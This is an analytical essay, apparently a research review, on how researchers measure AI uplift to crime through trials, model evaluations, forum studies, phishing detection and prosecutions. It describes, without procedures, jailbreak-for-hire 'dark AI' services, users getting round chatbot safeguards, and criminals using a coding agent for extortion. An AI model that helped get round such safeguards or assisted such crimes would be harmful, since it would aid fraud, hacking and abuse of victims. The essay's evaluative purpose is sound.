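A trial's control group is supposed to show what people would do without the model. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees found it increasingly hard to keep control groups from using AI, because anyone with internet access can open a chatbot. One contrasted this with drug trials, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. If a quarter of a control group secretly uses AI and benefits fully from it, the measured uplift is three quarters of the true uplift. Researchers respond by handing out restricted laptops, monitoring what people use, or offering an amnesty at the end to participants who admit to cheating.

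The trial also uses students and professionals in place of criminals. They do not have a criminal's motives, and they attempt the tasks that researchers set instead of looking for an easier crime. The trial measures their skill with AI at the time, but one interviewee pointed out that safety decisions often depend on how well people will do after several years of practice.

Safeguards also affect the result. Half of the RAND participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 per cent of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore estimates the uplift from hosted models with their safeguards on. An equally capable open-weight model with its safeguards removed could add more.

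Even a well-run trial dates quickly. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs by itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 altogether, with simple instructions and little supervision. The human participants had had up to eight hours. RAND published this result four weeks after the trial. Anyone who read only the trial would have concluded that the harder attacks were beyond novices, when novices who could install Claude Code no longer had to understand them. (The practice systems had no defenders watching them, as many real targets do.)

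### Scoring a model's answers

Evaluations need no volunteers, so researchers can test many more models and repeat the test whenever a new one appears. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at AISI tested 14 language models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. They divided each crime into six stages, from planning to scaling up, and wrote a pair of questions for each stage. Police specialists and policy officials reviewed the scenarios, questions and scoring rules.

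The team ran 20,088 evaluations, and another language model graded the answers on two six-point scales. One scale measured how ready an answer was for use in a crime, and the other measured how far it went beyond what a web search would find. On the first scale, the model's grades matched human experts' grades slightly less closely than the experts' grades matched each other, and on the second, about as closely.

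On readiness for use, 88.5 per cent of answers scored one or two, meaning they were refusals or generic information. On the second scale, 67.5 per cent scored that low. Only 5.6 per cent of all answers were usable as they stood, compared with 22.5 per cent of those from two open-weight models that had lost their safeguards through further training. Larger and newer models did not consistently score higher. The differences between models seem to have come more from refusals than from ability.

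The evaluation covered only text, so it left out cloned voices and faked video calls. AISI's summary of the work, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, cautions that generated images, audio and video may give a different amount of help. Much of the reported fraud involving AI uses synthetic images or video.

Mai and colleagues conclude that text models gave "relatively minimal uplift" unless users made extensive efforts to get round the safeguards. But they had no group using a search engine, and relied instead on experts' judgement of what a search would have found. They list this as a limitation and suggest adding a real comparison in future. Without one, the result is better described as low helpfulness than as low uplift.

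Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists using the internet, published a more alarming result in July 2026. It asked 27 models for help with preparing terrorist acts and judged that almost a third of nearly 2,500 answers gave meaningful uplift. Its comparison was more concrete than AISI's because it ran automated web searches to find what was already public. Models complied with 17 to 42 per cent of requests, depending on how the request was phrased, so the overall figure partly reflects the mix of questions in the test, as well as the mix of models, since 23 of the 27 were open-weight.

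Tech Against Terrorism treats its figures as lower bounds because each model got a single question with no follow-up. That is reasonable for the amount of help a persistent user could extract. But the figures may not be lower bounds on uplift, because nobody tried to use the answers, and a would-be attacker may already have the information that a model supplies.

### Whether a score can measure uplift

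Researchers who never observe people without the model have to get the baseline success rate from somewhere else.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, 12 of whom (11 per cent) clicked a link. Nobody received a human-written email for comparison, so the study can set a maximum for the uplift among these volunteers but no minimum. The uplift was 11 percentage points if none of them would have clicked on a human-written email, zero if 11 per cent would have, and negative if more would have.

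An evaluation of a model's answers provides even less information, because it measures neither rate. A model can score highly by writing something fraudsters already write well. Even a model with a low score can be useful to offenders if they ask better questions than those in the test or use it for a stage the test left out.

A score can be used to estimate uplift when another study has measured the baseline on the same task. The test of Claude Code was so informative because the earlier trial had found that almost nobody could complete the harder attacks, either without AI or with the chatbots of 2025. Nearly all of the agent's success on them was a gain over both baselines. Fraud has no such near-zero baseline, since people commit it successfully every day without AI, so we can infer very little about the uplift from a high score alone.

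Scores also allow comparisons between models. If a new model gives much more help than the last one on the same questions, its developer has reason to pay for a proper trial.

### How far behind the substitutes are

Most of these tests compare using a model with using a search engine or no AI. But the effect of one company's release depends on how good the other models available to offenders are, which researchers can measure. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, compares open-weight models with older closed (hosted) ones.

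GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. It therefore lagged closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data and gives a similar general gap between open and closed models of four to eight months.

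Such a lag suggests how many months a release brings a capability forward. If the same lag applied to fraud, which AISI did not test, an equivalent open model would arrive four to seven months after the first capable closed model. The company that released the closed model would then account for four to seven months of the $160,000 a year in the fraud example, or about $53,000 to $93,000. Under the older lag of six to ten months, the figure would have been $80,000 to $133,000. Each closed release has a smaller marginal effect when open models catch up faster, but victims' losses do not fall.

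For an open release, the nearest substitute may be another open model. On the short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from November 2025, and GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026. By this measure, the release of GLM-5.2 gave people who wanted a model nobody could monitor the equivalent of about three more months of progress in closed models.

A few months can still mean a large difference in ability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Progress is also uneven. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the jumps it saw in April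 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on hacking.

Two models with equal scores are not interchangeable to an offender, because a closed model comes with monitoring and safeguards that an open one lacks. The open model can also be cheaper. On tasks that both solved every time, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An open release can therefore increase the number of attempts even if it makes nothing new possible.

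The calculation also assumes that the open model would have arrived on the same date whatever the first company did. But developers sometimes train their models on the answers of a competitor's model, a practice called distillation. If the open model was distilled from the closed one, withholding the closed model would have delayed the open one too, and the release accounts for more crime than would be estimated from the lag alone.

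### From the laboratory to actual crime

Hughes, Collier and Thomas, who have studied discussions of AI on cybercrime forums, object that what is feasible in a laboratory is a poor guide to what criminals will adopt. Researchers in a trial give participants a tool and ask them to use it, but offenders may not trust the tool, may not want to learn it, or may already have something that works. If a model raises the success rate of fraudsters who use it from 2.0 to 2.4 per cent, but only one in ten uses it, the average success rate among all fraudsters rises to only 2.04 per cent.

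Before a release, tests are the only evidence about the new model itself. A company should also look at how offenders took up earlier models, since that helps to estimate the adoption rate, which a trial leaves out. But earlier adoption may mislead when the new model can do much more, or needs much less skill, than the ones offenders ignored. A company about to publish a model's weights can't wait to see whether offenders adopt it, because it can't take the weights back.

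The objection is also stronger against trials that find a large uplift, which may overstate the effect on crime because offenders may never use the model. It is weaker against a trial that finds no uplift, provided the researchers had enough participants and made a serious effort to get the most out of the model, because wider adoption of a tool that doesn't help would not raise the success rate. RAND's trial came close to finding no uplift for its harder attacks, but that result applies to the chatbots of 2025 and not to the agents of spring 2026.

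## Studies of what offenders actually use

Offenders rarely answer surveys, so most evidence about how they use AI comes from what they write to one another on internet forums, and some comes from the messages they send to victims.

### How researchers collect and read a forum

A cybercrime forum looks much like any other discussion site. Members ask for help, advertise services, share methods and quarrel. Some forums are on the open web and others are on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software such as Tor. Researchers write a program that goes through a forum page by page and saves the text, date and username of each post. They usually do not post. Sundriyal and colleagues, for example, never opened an account on Dread.

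The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre keeps an archive of this kind, called CrimeBB, and licenses it to academic researchers. It holds more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from over 15 years. That is too much to read, so researchers search it for keywords, sort the results by computer and read a sample by hand, and they can miss relevant material at each step.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used the archive to study how cybercriminals had taken up generative AI. They searched for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI in plain language), and collected the whole of any thread with at least one matching post. This produced 808,526 threads. They kept the 97,895 that began in or after November 2022, the month ChatGPT launched. The latest was from 10 December 2025.

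Many of these threads had nothing to do with AI, because the search terms included everyday words such as "model" and "prompt". The date cutoff may also have removed some threads about AI, because the researchers dropped older threads even if members later discussed ChatGPT in them. They assumed that forum rules lead members to start new threads for new subjects.

Next they ran a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content. It produced 122 topics. They identified 11 as being about AI, and none of these ever exceeded 100 threads in a month. Threads that fitted no topic went into a leftover pile. To see how much AI discussion ended up there, the researchers checked six AI boards on one forum and found 43.7 per cent of their threads in the pile. A topic also needed at least ten threads. The counts can therefore track an established subject over time, but they could easily miss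 a new criminal use of AI that only a handful of people had discussed.

The team drew 300 threads at random across forums and dates for close reading, and another 300 spread across the topics. They added 2,603 more by using a small language model, run on their own computers, to find threads in which members described how AI had changed their work or got them past an obstacle. About 80 per cent of these threads were relevant, but the labels giving the reason for each choice were nearly always wrong, so the researchers discarded the labels and pooled the threads. A trial on 100 threads had not exposed the problem because fewer than five carried the labels that mattered most.

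The language model selected 81 per cent of the 3,203 threads, and the researchers warn that its selection would be wholly misleading if taken alone. It favoured long discussions of AI-assisted programming and missed more common uses that turned up in the random samples. One of the team also read more than 20,000 further discussions, so they are less likely to have overlooked something large. However, the researchers are openly sceptical of the claims people make for AI, and their expectations could have influenced how they read the discussions. The findings are the judgements of people who know these forums well, and cannot be converted into a percentage of offenders who use AI.

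### Where AI caught on

Hughes and colleagues found most adoption in schemes that make very little money per attempt and already depended on automation. Some members run websites solely to earn advertising income, and they used language models to fill the pages with text and raise their Google rankings. Others wanted social media bots that behaved less mechanically, or mass-produced e-books. Such schemes often bring in only a few hundred dollars a week, and some are hardly crimes.

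Members also used AI in romance scams and in the related trade of posing as a woman to sell sexual conversation. Some used it to keep up more conversations at once, others to make a few conversations more convincing. One described answering customers in a cloned voice and, when pressed, appearing on a faked video call. Other members thought the automated chats were easy to spot, and one predicted that of 5,000 people who tried to copy a successful AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail.

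Some effects of AI worked against offenders. Romance scammers complained that lonely people were turning to AI companions instead, and that those who remained had become more suspicious. Owners of the advertising websites blamed Google's AI summaries for their falling income. Changes like these lower the success rate in the formula for harm, so a researcher who counted only how many offenders had adopted AI would overestimate the uplift.

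AI could also add to crime without offenders using it. From mid-2025, forum members worried increasingly about losing programming work to AI. Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs might push skilled developers into fraud and similar schemes, and that this could be the most important effect. They have no evidence yet that this has happened. If it did, the extra crime would count towards the total uplift from AI, but investigators would find no trace of AI in the offences.

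Programmers on the forums used AI to save time on routine work, much of it for legitimate jobs or hobbies. Beginners got little from it. Several members explained that a person has to understand code well enough to notice the AI's mistakes. The forums are also full of ready-made tools, often free, that beginners could use instead. The right baseline for a novice hacker in 2025 was therefore downloading a tool, not writing one unaided, and a chatbot added hardly anything to that. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new security flaw, and almost no discussion of using AI agents to run the business side of cybercrime.

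### "Dark AI" services

From 2023, sellers on the forums advertised "dark AI" chatbots that would supposedly help with any crime. WormGPT became the best known. Newspapers and security companies covered these products heavily, and forum members constantly asked for free access. Hughes and colleagues looked for successful users and found no significant evidence of any. Most of the discussion was speculation, or excitement that a chatbot would discuss crime at all.

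In 2024, the apparent developers of one widely reported product admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot, and that anyone could do as well or better by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. Interest in the products had begun to fall by then, and members turned to defeating the safeguards of mainstream models. From late 2024 they complained that this had become difficult, because methods that worked seldom lasted more than a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards limit large-scale criminal use, even though determined people can get past them, because a business can't easily depend on a tool that keeps breaking.

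An earlier study by Lin and colleagues, done in 2023 and published in 2024, examined 212 such services, which ran on only eight underlying systems. The researchers used services of this kind to produce malicious code, phishing emails and fake websites, then tested the emails and websites on paid online participants. The number of services does not indicate how many customers they had or what those customers managed to do. Customers could also have bought much the same product from another seller.

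### Counting mentions on a fraud forum

Unlike the Cambridge team, which gives judgements, Sundriyal and colleagues give numbers in their study of Dread. They searched 373,024 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026 for 32 terms connected with AI and found 1,102 containing at least one, or 0.30 per cent. By their calculation, the monthly average rose twentyfold after ChatGPT's launch, from 1.4 to 29.1.

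The second rate is slightly too high. Sundriyal and colleagues divided the 1,019 later mentions by 35 months, but the period from the launch to the end of January 2026 is 38 months, which gives 26.8 mentions a month. A bigger problem is that their list includes names such as ChatGPT and WormGPT, which nobody could have mentioned before those products existed, so some increase was certain. They also counted mentions per month rather than as a share of all posts. Activity in these communities ranged from about 250 to 7,500 posts and comments a month, so mentions would rise when a forum got busier, even if interest in AI stayed the same.

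The increase is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but it started from almost nothing. Only about 1 per cent of posts and comments in the hacking community mention AI, so the researchers use a strong word when they describe it as saturating the communities where members build up knowledge. Names of products built for crime, such as WormGPT, made up 109 of the 1,458 matching terms.

In the communities that deal in stolen card data, posts about AI drew a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. In the hacking community, where AI came up most often, they drew no more comments than usual. Sundriyal and colleagues interpret this as curiosity about something new, which fades as people get used to it.

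### Sexual imagery on 4chan

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people post a photograph of someone and ask for a sexual version. They collected 80,366 posts between 27 January and 8 March 2026 and identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people in them, almost 600 a day.

They used software to sort the material. They checked a random sample of 200 videos, found that more than 98 per cent were AI-generated, and counted all 8,203 videos as AI-generated. Some items may be misclassified, but errors of that size would not change the overall pattern. They estimated that Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models, produced 42 per cent of the images whose model they tried to identify. A single open-weight video model produced two thirds of the videos.

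The board received 16,876 requests in those six weeks, three quarters of them for images of people who were not celebrities. At least 22.6 per cent of all requests were successful, and probably more, because the researchers matched requests to results by face recognition, which fails when a face is unclear. Cui and colleagues report that 56 per cent of finished items showed ordinary people, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier research, and call the difference a shift. Ordinary people may well have become more common targets, but this comparison can't establish it, because the earlier research covered other kinds of site, such as MrDeepFakes, a marketplace that allowed only celebrity targets.

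The study also does not measure uplift, since it has no figures for the same board before image generators existed. Some of the items might otherwise have been made with Photoshop or face-swapping software, but the people asking for images generally lacked the skill to use these tools, so older methods seem unlikely to have met most of this demand.

### Why the picture differs by crime

AI makes the most difference where the thing it produces used to be scarce, which explains why novices on a hacking forum find it disappointing while a 4chan board uses it to produce hundreds of images a day. Sexual pictures of an acquaintance were hard to get before AI, whereas novice hackers already had plenty of tools. A fraudster's main difficulty may be getting the money out, which better messages do not solve.

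The evidence also suggests why people who manipulate search results adopted AI early. They need huge amounts of mediocre text and lose almost nothing when a page fails, whereas a criminal who relies on faulty code can lose a victim or get caught.

Imagery also requires fewer AI users to cause harm. On the 4chan board, 61 named users who had each posted at least five items produced about a fifth of the total, and one of them produced 780. The real concentration could be greater, since more than 90 per cent of posts were anonymous. People who had never run a model could get an image by asking for one. If researchers had surveyed the board's members and correctly found that few of them used AI, they would have badly underestimated the harm.

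Newcomers to this kind of abuse can also find teachers. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, analysed 282,154 comments from 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit, from June to November 2025. They found that people who taught others were linked to 56.3 per cent of the cases in which a newcomer became a creator. The link doesn't prove that those newcomers would have given up without help. Named users wrote only 12,069 of the 4chan comments, so most users there can't be followed from one post to the next, and the figure probably describes an unusually committed minority. Still, the Cambridge team looked for a similar community teaching members to write malicious software with AI and did not find one.

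How a model is released also affects how offenders use it. In 2025 the most capable programming models were hosted, with safeguards that forum members found tiresome to evade. The main image models were open, so nobody could withdraw them. Cui and colleagues examined an archive of adapted image models, most of them copied from well-known hosting sites, and found that 63 per cent of the models had been deleted from the original site at least once but could still be downloaded.

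Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of abusive images as a sign of how well safeguards work. In 2023 one forum member was selling them for $1 each, which customers would have had little reason to pay if they could all have made the images themselves. In early 2026 Grok, the image generator built into the social network X, began producing sexualised images of real people on request. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million such images in 11 days, more than a hundred times the number they found on 4chan in six weeks. Studies of underground forums would have missed these images because they were made on a mainstream service.

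Part of the contrast comes from what researchers can see. They could examine the abusive images on the 4chan board, but on hacking forums they see only discussion, since the break-ins happen elsewhere. If 4chan's users had kept their images private and only discussed software in public, AI would have looked much less important there.

### AI in the messages themselves

Researchers can use email to study crime without relying on what offenders tell each other. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that the security company Barracuda caught between February 2022 and April 2025. The research team came from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda.

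Emails carry no reliable label showing who wrote them, so the researchers assumed that people had written practically all the emails sent before ChatGPT's launch, and counted any that a detector marked as AI-written as false alarms. They also tested three detectors on AI emails they had generated. All three detectors showed a steady rise in AI-written emails after the launch. Using the most precise one, the researchers estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing at least 51 per cent of spam and 14 per cent of business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment.

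Errors in a detector affect the two figures very differently. The share it flags can be converted into a true share as follows:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose, with invented error rates, that a detector catches 80 per cent of AI emails and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. If it flags 51 per cent of spam and 14 per cent of business email compromise, the true AI-written shares are 63 per cent and 16 per cent. If people have started to write more like chatbots since 2022, and the false alarm rate has risen to 10 per cent, the true shares are 59 per cent and 6 per cent. The estimate for spam changes little, but the estimate for business email compromise falls by more than half. Researchers can't tell from emails written before ChatGPT whether the false alarm rate has risen in this way.

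The sample also contains only emails that Barracuda caught, so if AI helps messages get past filters, the most successful ones are missing. Some phishing emails contain text that victims can't see, and some put text that victims do read in attachments. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) describes a newer collection of 3.8 million phishing emails, from which the researchers removed invisible text that senders add to confuse filters. About one in eight of the 2.9 million usable emails had an attachment, such as an image or PDF. A detector that reads only the body of an email would miss any text in the attachment.

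Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the AI emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes than the human ones, but conveyed no more urgency. Some senders seemed to be producing many variants of one message to see which worked best. The company concludes that attackers mainly use AI to polish their writing and have kept their old tactics. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) quotes Hao as saying that this makes spam harder to detect and potentially more convincing. That is plausible, but the study did not measure how many people the emails fooled.

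The 51 per cent therefore resembles the AI-involved loss in the fraud example and is not an estimate of uplift. Much spam is also just unwanted advertising, so the lower figure for business email compromise is more relevant to serious fraud. That figure may be lower because fraudsters who carefully pick a few targets gain less from being able to produce text easily. Their emails also tend to be short, which makes AI writing harder to detect, so measurement error may explain some of the gap.

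### From talk to crime

Forum discussion can be a poor guide to how widely criminals use AI. By April 2025 AI was writing half the spam in Barracuda's collection, but it came up in well under 1 per cent of what fraudsters wrote on Dread. These figures don't conflict, because spammers and Dread's members are mostly different people. They show that a tool can become routine in one part of online crime while people in another part barely mention it.

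People who have found a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet about it. But Hughes and colleagues argue that forum members also gain status and customers by showing off a method that works, so real success with AI should have produced guides, services and a market for them. They note that this did happen with AI-written articles used to manipulate search results.

Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues suggest that it declined because the methods had begun to work and there was less to discuss. If so, the example poses a difficulty for their argument, because a lack of discussion can mean that a method works. The argument is stronger if it rests on an early burst of discussion, which search manipulation had and malicious programming lacked. It then concerns how new methods spread on open forums, and it is fairly persuasive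 for the people who use those forums.

Silence on public forums is stronger evidence against heavy AI use if heavy use would probably have left signs there. Suppose that a transformation of everyday hacking would have an 80 per cent chance of leaving clear signs on these forums. The chance of silence would be 20 per cent with a transformation and close to 100 per cent without one, so silence would be about five times as likely if little had changed, which makes it decent evidence that little has. An organised gang that recruits by invitation might have only a 10 per cent chance of leaving public signs. Silence would then be 90 per cent likely even if the gang used AI every day, so it would be almost no evidence that the gang didn't. These probabilities are invented, but no one has measured the real ones.

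Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their archive reveals little about closed groups, and they did not set out to study organised crime or states. They suspect that AI-assisted fraud against companies is mainly the work of more professional operations. Some communities may also have moved to Telegram or Discord. These gaps matter a great deal for estimating harm because a few professional groups can steal more than thousands of novices. Most of what researchers know about such groups comes from court cases and AI developers' own reports of misuse.

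Forum posts can also exaggerate criminals' use of AI. Sellers claim that AI built their products because the claim sounds impressive, and many posts about faked voices and video only repeat news stories. Counting those posts as adoption would make AI seem more useful to criminals than it was.

### Forums since the end of 2025

The Cambridge archive's threads end on 10 December 2025, Sundriyal and colleagues' data end in January 2026, and the 4chan study's data end on 8 March 2026. All three datasets predate the much more capable hacking models of April 2026.

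This matters a lot for hacking but hardly at all for sexual imagery, where adoption was already heavy. The forum members who told beginners that AI wouldn't help them said the reason was that the user had to find and correct its mistakes. An agent such as Claude Code removes much of that burden by running its own code, detecting failures and trying again, as RAND's test of it showed. The other obstacle was the safeguards on hosted models, but by mid-2026 those models were only months ahead of open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

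Hughes and colleagues noted that some innovation in 2026 might change the situation. Their finding that novices gained little is still good evidence about the chatbots and coding assistants of 2023 to 2025, but poor evidence about agents. Offenders may still be slow to adopt agents, as parts of Dread were with earlier tools, and novices with a capable agent would still have to choose victims, avoid detection and collect the money. Repeating the Cambridge study on threads from the second half of 2026 would show whether beginners on the same forums had changed their minds.

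## Individual cases: prosecutions and developers' reports

Court files and AI companies' published reports on banned accounts cover some of the professional criminals and lone attackers whom forum studies miss. They can also link a model to an actual crime.

### How investigators identify the tool

Tool attribution is evidence that an offender used a particular tool in a particular crime. *United States v. Anderegg* includes most of the usual kinds of this evidence. Federal prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, of making sexual images of children with Stable Diffusion and sending some of them to a 15-year-old boy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government’s Brief in Support of Detention* (2024) describes how police traced the images to him. Instagram detected images sent in October 2023 and reported the account. Police obtained the account's contents with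 a warrant and found messages in which the user explained that he made the images with Stable Diffusion. Internet records led them to Anderegg's home, where they seized a laptop containing the program, the prompts he had given it and more than 13,000 AI-generated images. Hundreds of these, possibly thousands, were sexual images of children. He told officers that he was familiar with Stable Diffusion.

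Data in an image file, an offender's confession and company records are each weaker evidence alone than together. Some image generators write the model's name and the user's request into the image file, but this information often disappears when people share the picture. Offenders can also be wrong about which tool they used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model, so a customer who confessed to using Claude would have named the wrong model. Company records can point to the wrong person, too. One hacker in the same report ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a hosted model, so the traffic seemed to come from the keys' owners.

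Even perfect attribution shows only that the offender used the tool. It does not establish that the tool helped, or the much stronger claim that the crime would not have happened without it. Uplift depends on that last claim, which courts seldom have to decide.

In England, AI makes little difference to a defendant's guilt. After the conviction of Hugh Nelson, who made abuse images to order, a prosecutor quoted in the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who used AI technology to create child sexual abuse images jailed* warned that the law treats AI or computer-generated indecent images of children the same as real photographs. In American courts, how an image was made matters for constitutional reasons. A trial judge dismissed the charge that Anderegg possessed the images, finding the law unconstitutional as applied to him. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in August 2026, according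 to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026). The judges had concerns about hyper-realistic AI images but felt bound by Supreme Court precedent. The Daily Wire's *You Can't Be Charged for Possessing AI Child Porn, Court Rules* reported that the charges of producing and distributing the material, and of sending it to a minor, were still pending.

Nobody in that dispute had to ask whether Anderegg could have obtained similar pictures another way, but the prosecutors' brief contains evidence on the point. About four years earlier, police had noticed someone using his home internet connection to request known CSAM over a file-sharing network. He admitted using and deleting the file-sharing program, and no charges followed. Prosecutors cite the episode to argue that he is dangerous. In an estimate of uplift, it would also suggest that he already had another source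 of abuse material.

### Rating the model's part in a crime

A four-step scale helps to make such judgements explicit:

- **Incidental:** the offender used the model, but the crime would have gone much the same way without it.
- **Time-saving:** the offender could have done the same work without the model, but more slowly or at greater cost.
- **Quality-raising:** the offender could have committed the crime anyway, but the model made it more convincing or more harmful.
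- **Apparently necessary:** nothing on record suggests that the offender had another way to commit the crime.

The whole crime counts as uplift only if it could not have happened without the model. A model that saves offenders time adds to crime if they spend that time on further attempts, and one that improves their work adds the extra success or damage that results. Compared with a world without generative AI, five well-known cases rate as follows.

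| Case | What the model supplied | Substitute | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderegg, Wisconsin (alleged) | Realistic sexual images of children | Existing material from file-sharing networks | Apparently necessary for making the images, at most quality-raising for sending obscene material to a minor |
| Nelson, England | Some part in turning photographs into abuse images | Conventional graphics software and his own training | Time-saving or quality-raising |
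| Hayashi, Tokyo | Help with writing malicious software | Ready-made malicious software | Apparently necessary for writing it, doubtful for an attack |
| Las Vegas explosion | Answers about explosives | Public information | Incidental or time-saving |
| Palm Springs bombing | Answers about explosives | Public information and a human accomplice | Incidental |

If the baseline included rivals' models, nearly every rating would fall, because another model could probably have done the same job.

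Anderegg has two ratings because the rating depends on which crime is counted. Nothing in the brief suggests that he could have made thousands of photorealistic images by hand, but a person can send obscene material to a minor without having made it. The same problem arises with an American soldier in Alaska. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Army Soldier Arrested for Using AI to Generate Child Pornography*, he faced charges of receiving and possessing abuse files as well as generating images. The generated images are all extra material if offenders like these make them in addition to downloading files, but part of the effect is substitution if they make them instead of downloading.

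AI may have played only a modest part in Nelson's case, though newspapers presented his conviction as a landmark AI case. He pleaded guilty to 16 charges, received an 18-year sentence in October 2024, and admitted earning about £5,000 in 18 months from selling images, some based on photographs of real children. According to The Star's *British man sentenced to 18 years for using AI* (2024), police said he used software from the US company Daz 3D, which has an "AI function". Daz 3D is best known for conventional programs that pose and render human figures. Nelson also had a master's degree in graphics, according to The Independent's *Paedophile who made ‘chilling’ AI child abuse images jailed in landmark case*, so he could probably have made similar images without AI, though more slowly or less realistically.

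The dates support this reading. Police arrested Nelson in June 2023. If his 18 months of sales ended then, they began around December 2021, eight months before Stable Diffusion's release. BBC's *Man who made 'depraved' child images with AI jailed* reported that he charged £80 to create a new character. A forum seller in the same year asked $1 for an AI image. A character can appear in many images, so the prices aren't directly comparable, but £80 suggests fairly slow, skilled work.

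The Tokyo case is a better candidate for uplift. In October 2024 a court found Ryuki Hayashi, 25, guilty of using generative AI to create a virus resembling ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. He received a suspended three-year sentence. *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) relays a report that he was the first person in Japan convicted of a crime involving generative AI. Friday Digital's *A 25-year-old IT amateur man* describes someone without professional skills, who probably couldn't have written the program alone. But he may not have needed to, since beginners can get ready-made tools on hacking forums. And the court convicted him of creating the virus, which is a crime whether or not the virus harms anyone.

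Hayashi told police that he wanted to "earn easy money" and thought he "could do anything" with AI, according to Arab News. People who believe this may attempt crimes they would not otherwise have considered, even if the model turns out to be little help, and a test of ability would miss this effect.

In the two explosions, the models answered the men's questions, and both men also had other sources. Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army master sergeant, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck that exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about acquiring and using explosives. The sheriff said it was the first case he knew of on US soil in which someone used ChatGPT to help build a particular device. OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT's answers contained information already public online, along with warnings. Experts interviewed for the Las Vegas Review-Journal's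 *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role should cause concern.

OpenAI has an interest in giving that reply, but researchers with access to the chat logs could test it. They could ask people to find the same information with a search engine and record how long it took. If searching took an hour longer than using ChatGPT, ChatGPT saved Livelsberger an hour. If most people failed to find or understand the material, OpenAI's defence would be much weaker, even though every fact was public.

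The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had asked an AI chat application about explosives. Press headlines collected by the AI Incident Database said that the program had helped to plan the attack. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* that a person, Daniel Park, also helped him by shipping and paying for large quantities of a chemical used to make explosives. Park's purchases began in October 2022, according to a complaint described in OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025). ChatGPT launched a month later. This timing doesn't prove that anyone was already planning the attack, but a chatbot could not have supplied the chemical.

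Five famous cases can't show how often AI matters, and existing collections of cases are not much help. *AI on Trial*, a dataset described in Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Regulation*, contains 500 cases from 39 countries and jurisdictions, but it covers AI litigation in general. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry for the Anderegg appeal ruling, *US Court Rules Private Possession of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Protected* (2026), so a count of its entries is not a count of crimes. A more useful dataset would include every prosecution for one offence in one area, with or without AI, and rate the model's role in each. It might need to be large, since an article published by the College of Policing after the Nelson case described child abuse investigations involving AI as "still the outlier".

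### What developers say their models contributed

AI companies can often examine an offender's whole exchange with a hosted model, including requests the model refused, which police may never obtain. Anthropic (2025) published a set of such cases that August, including a romance scam bot and a shop for stolen payment cards. In the most prominent case, criminals used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* gives the company's interpretation that AI lowers the technical barriers to cybercrime. The case is evidence of real use, but estimating uplift would also require knowing how many organisations the same criminals could have extorted without Claude Code.

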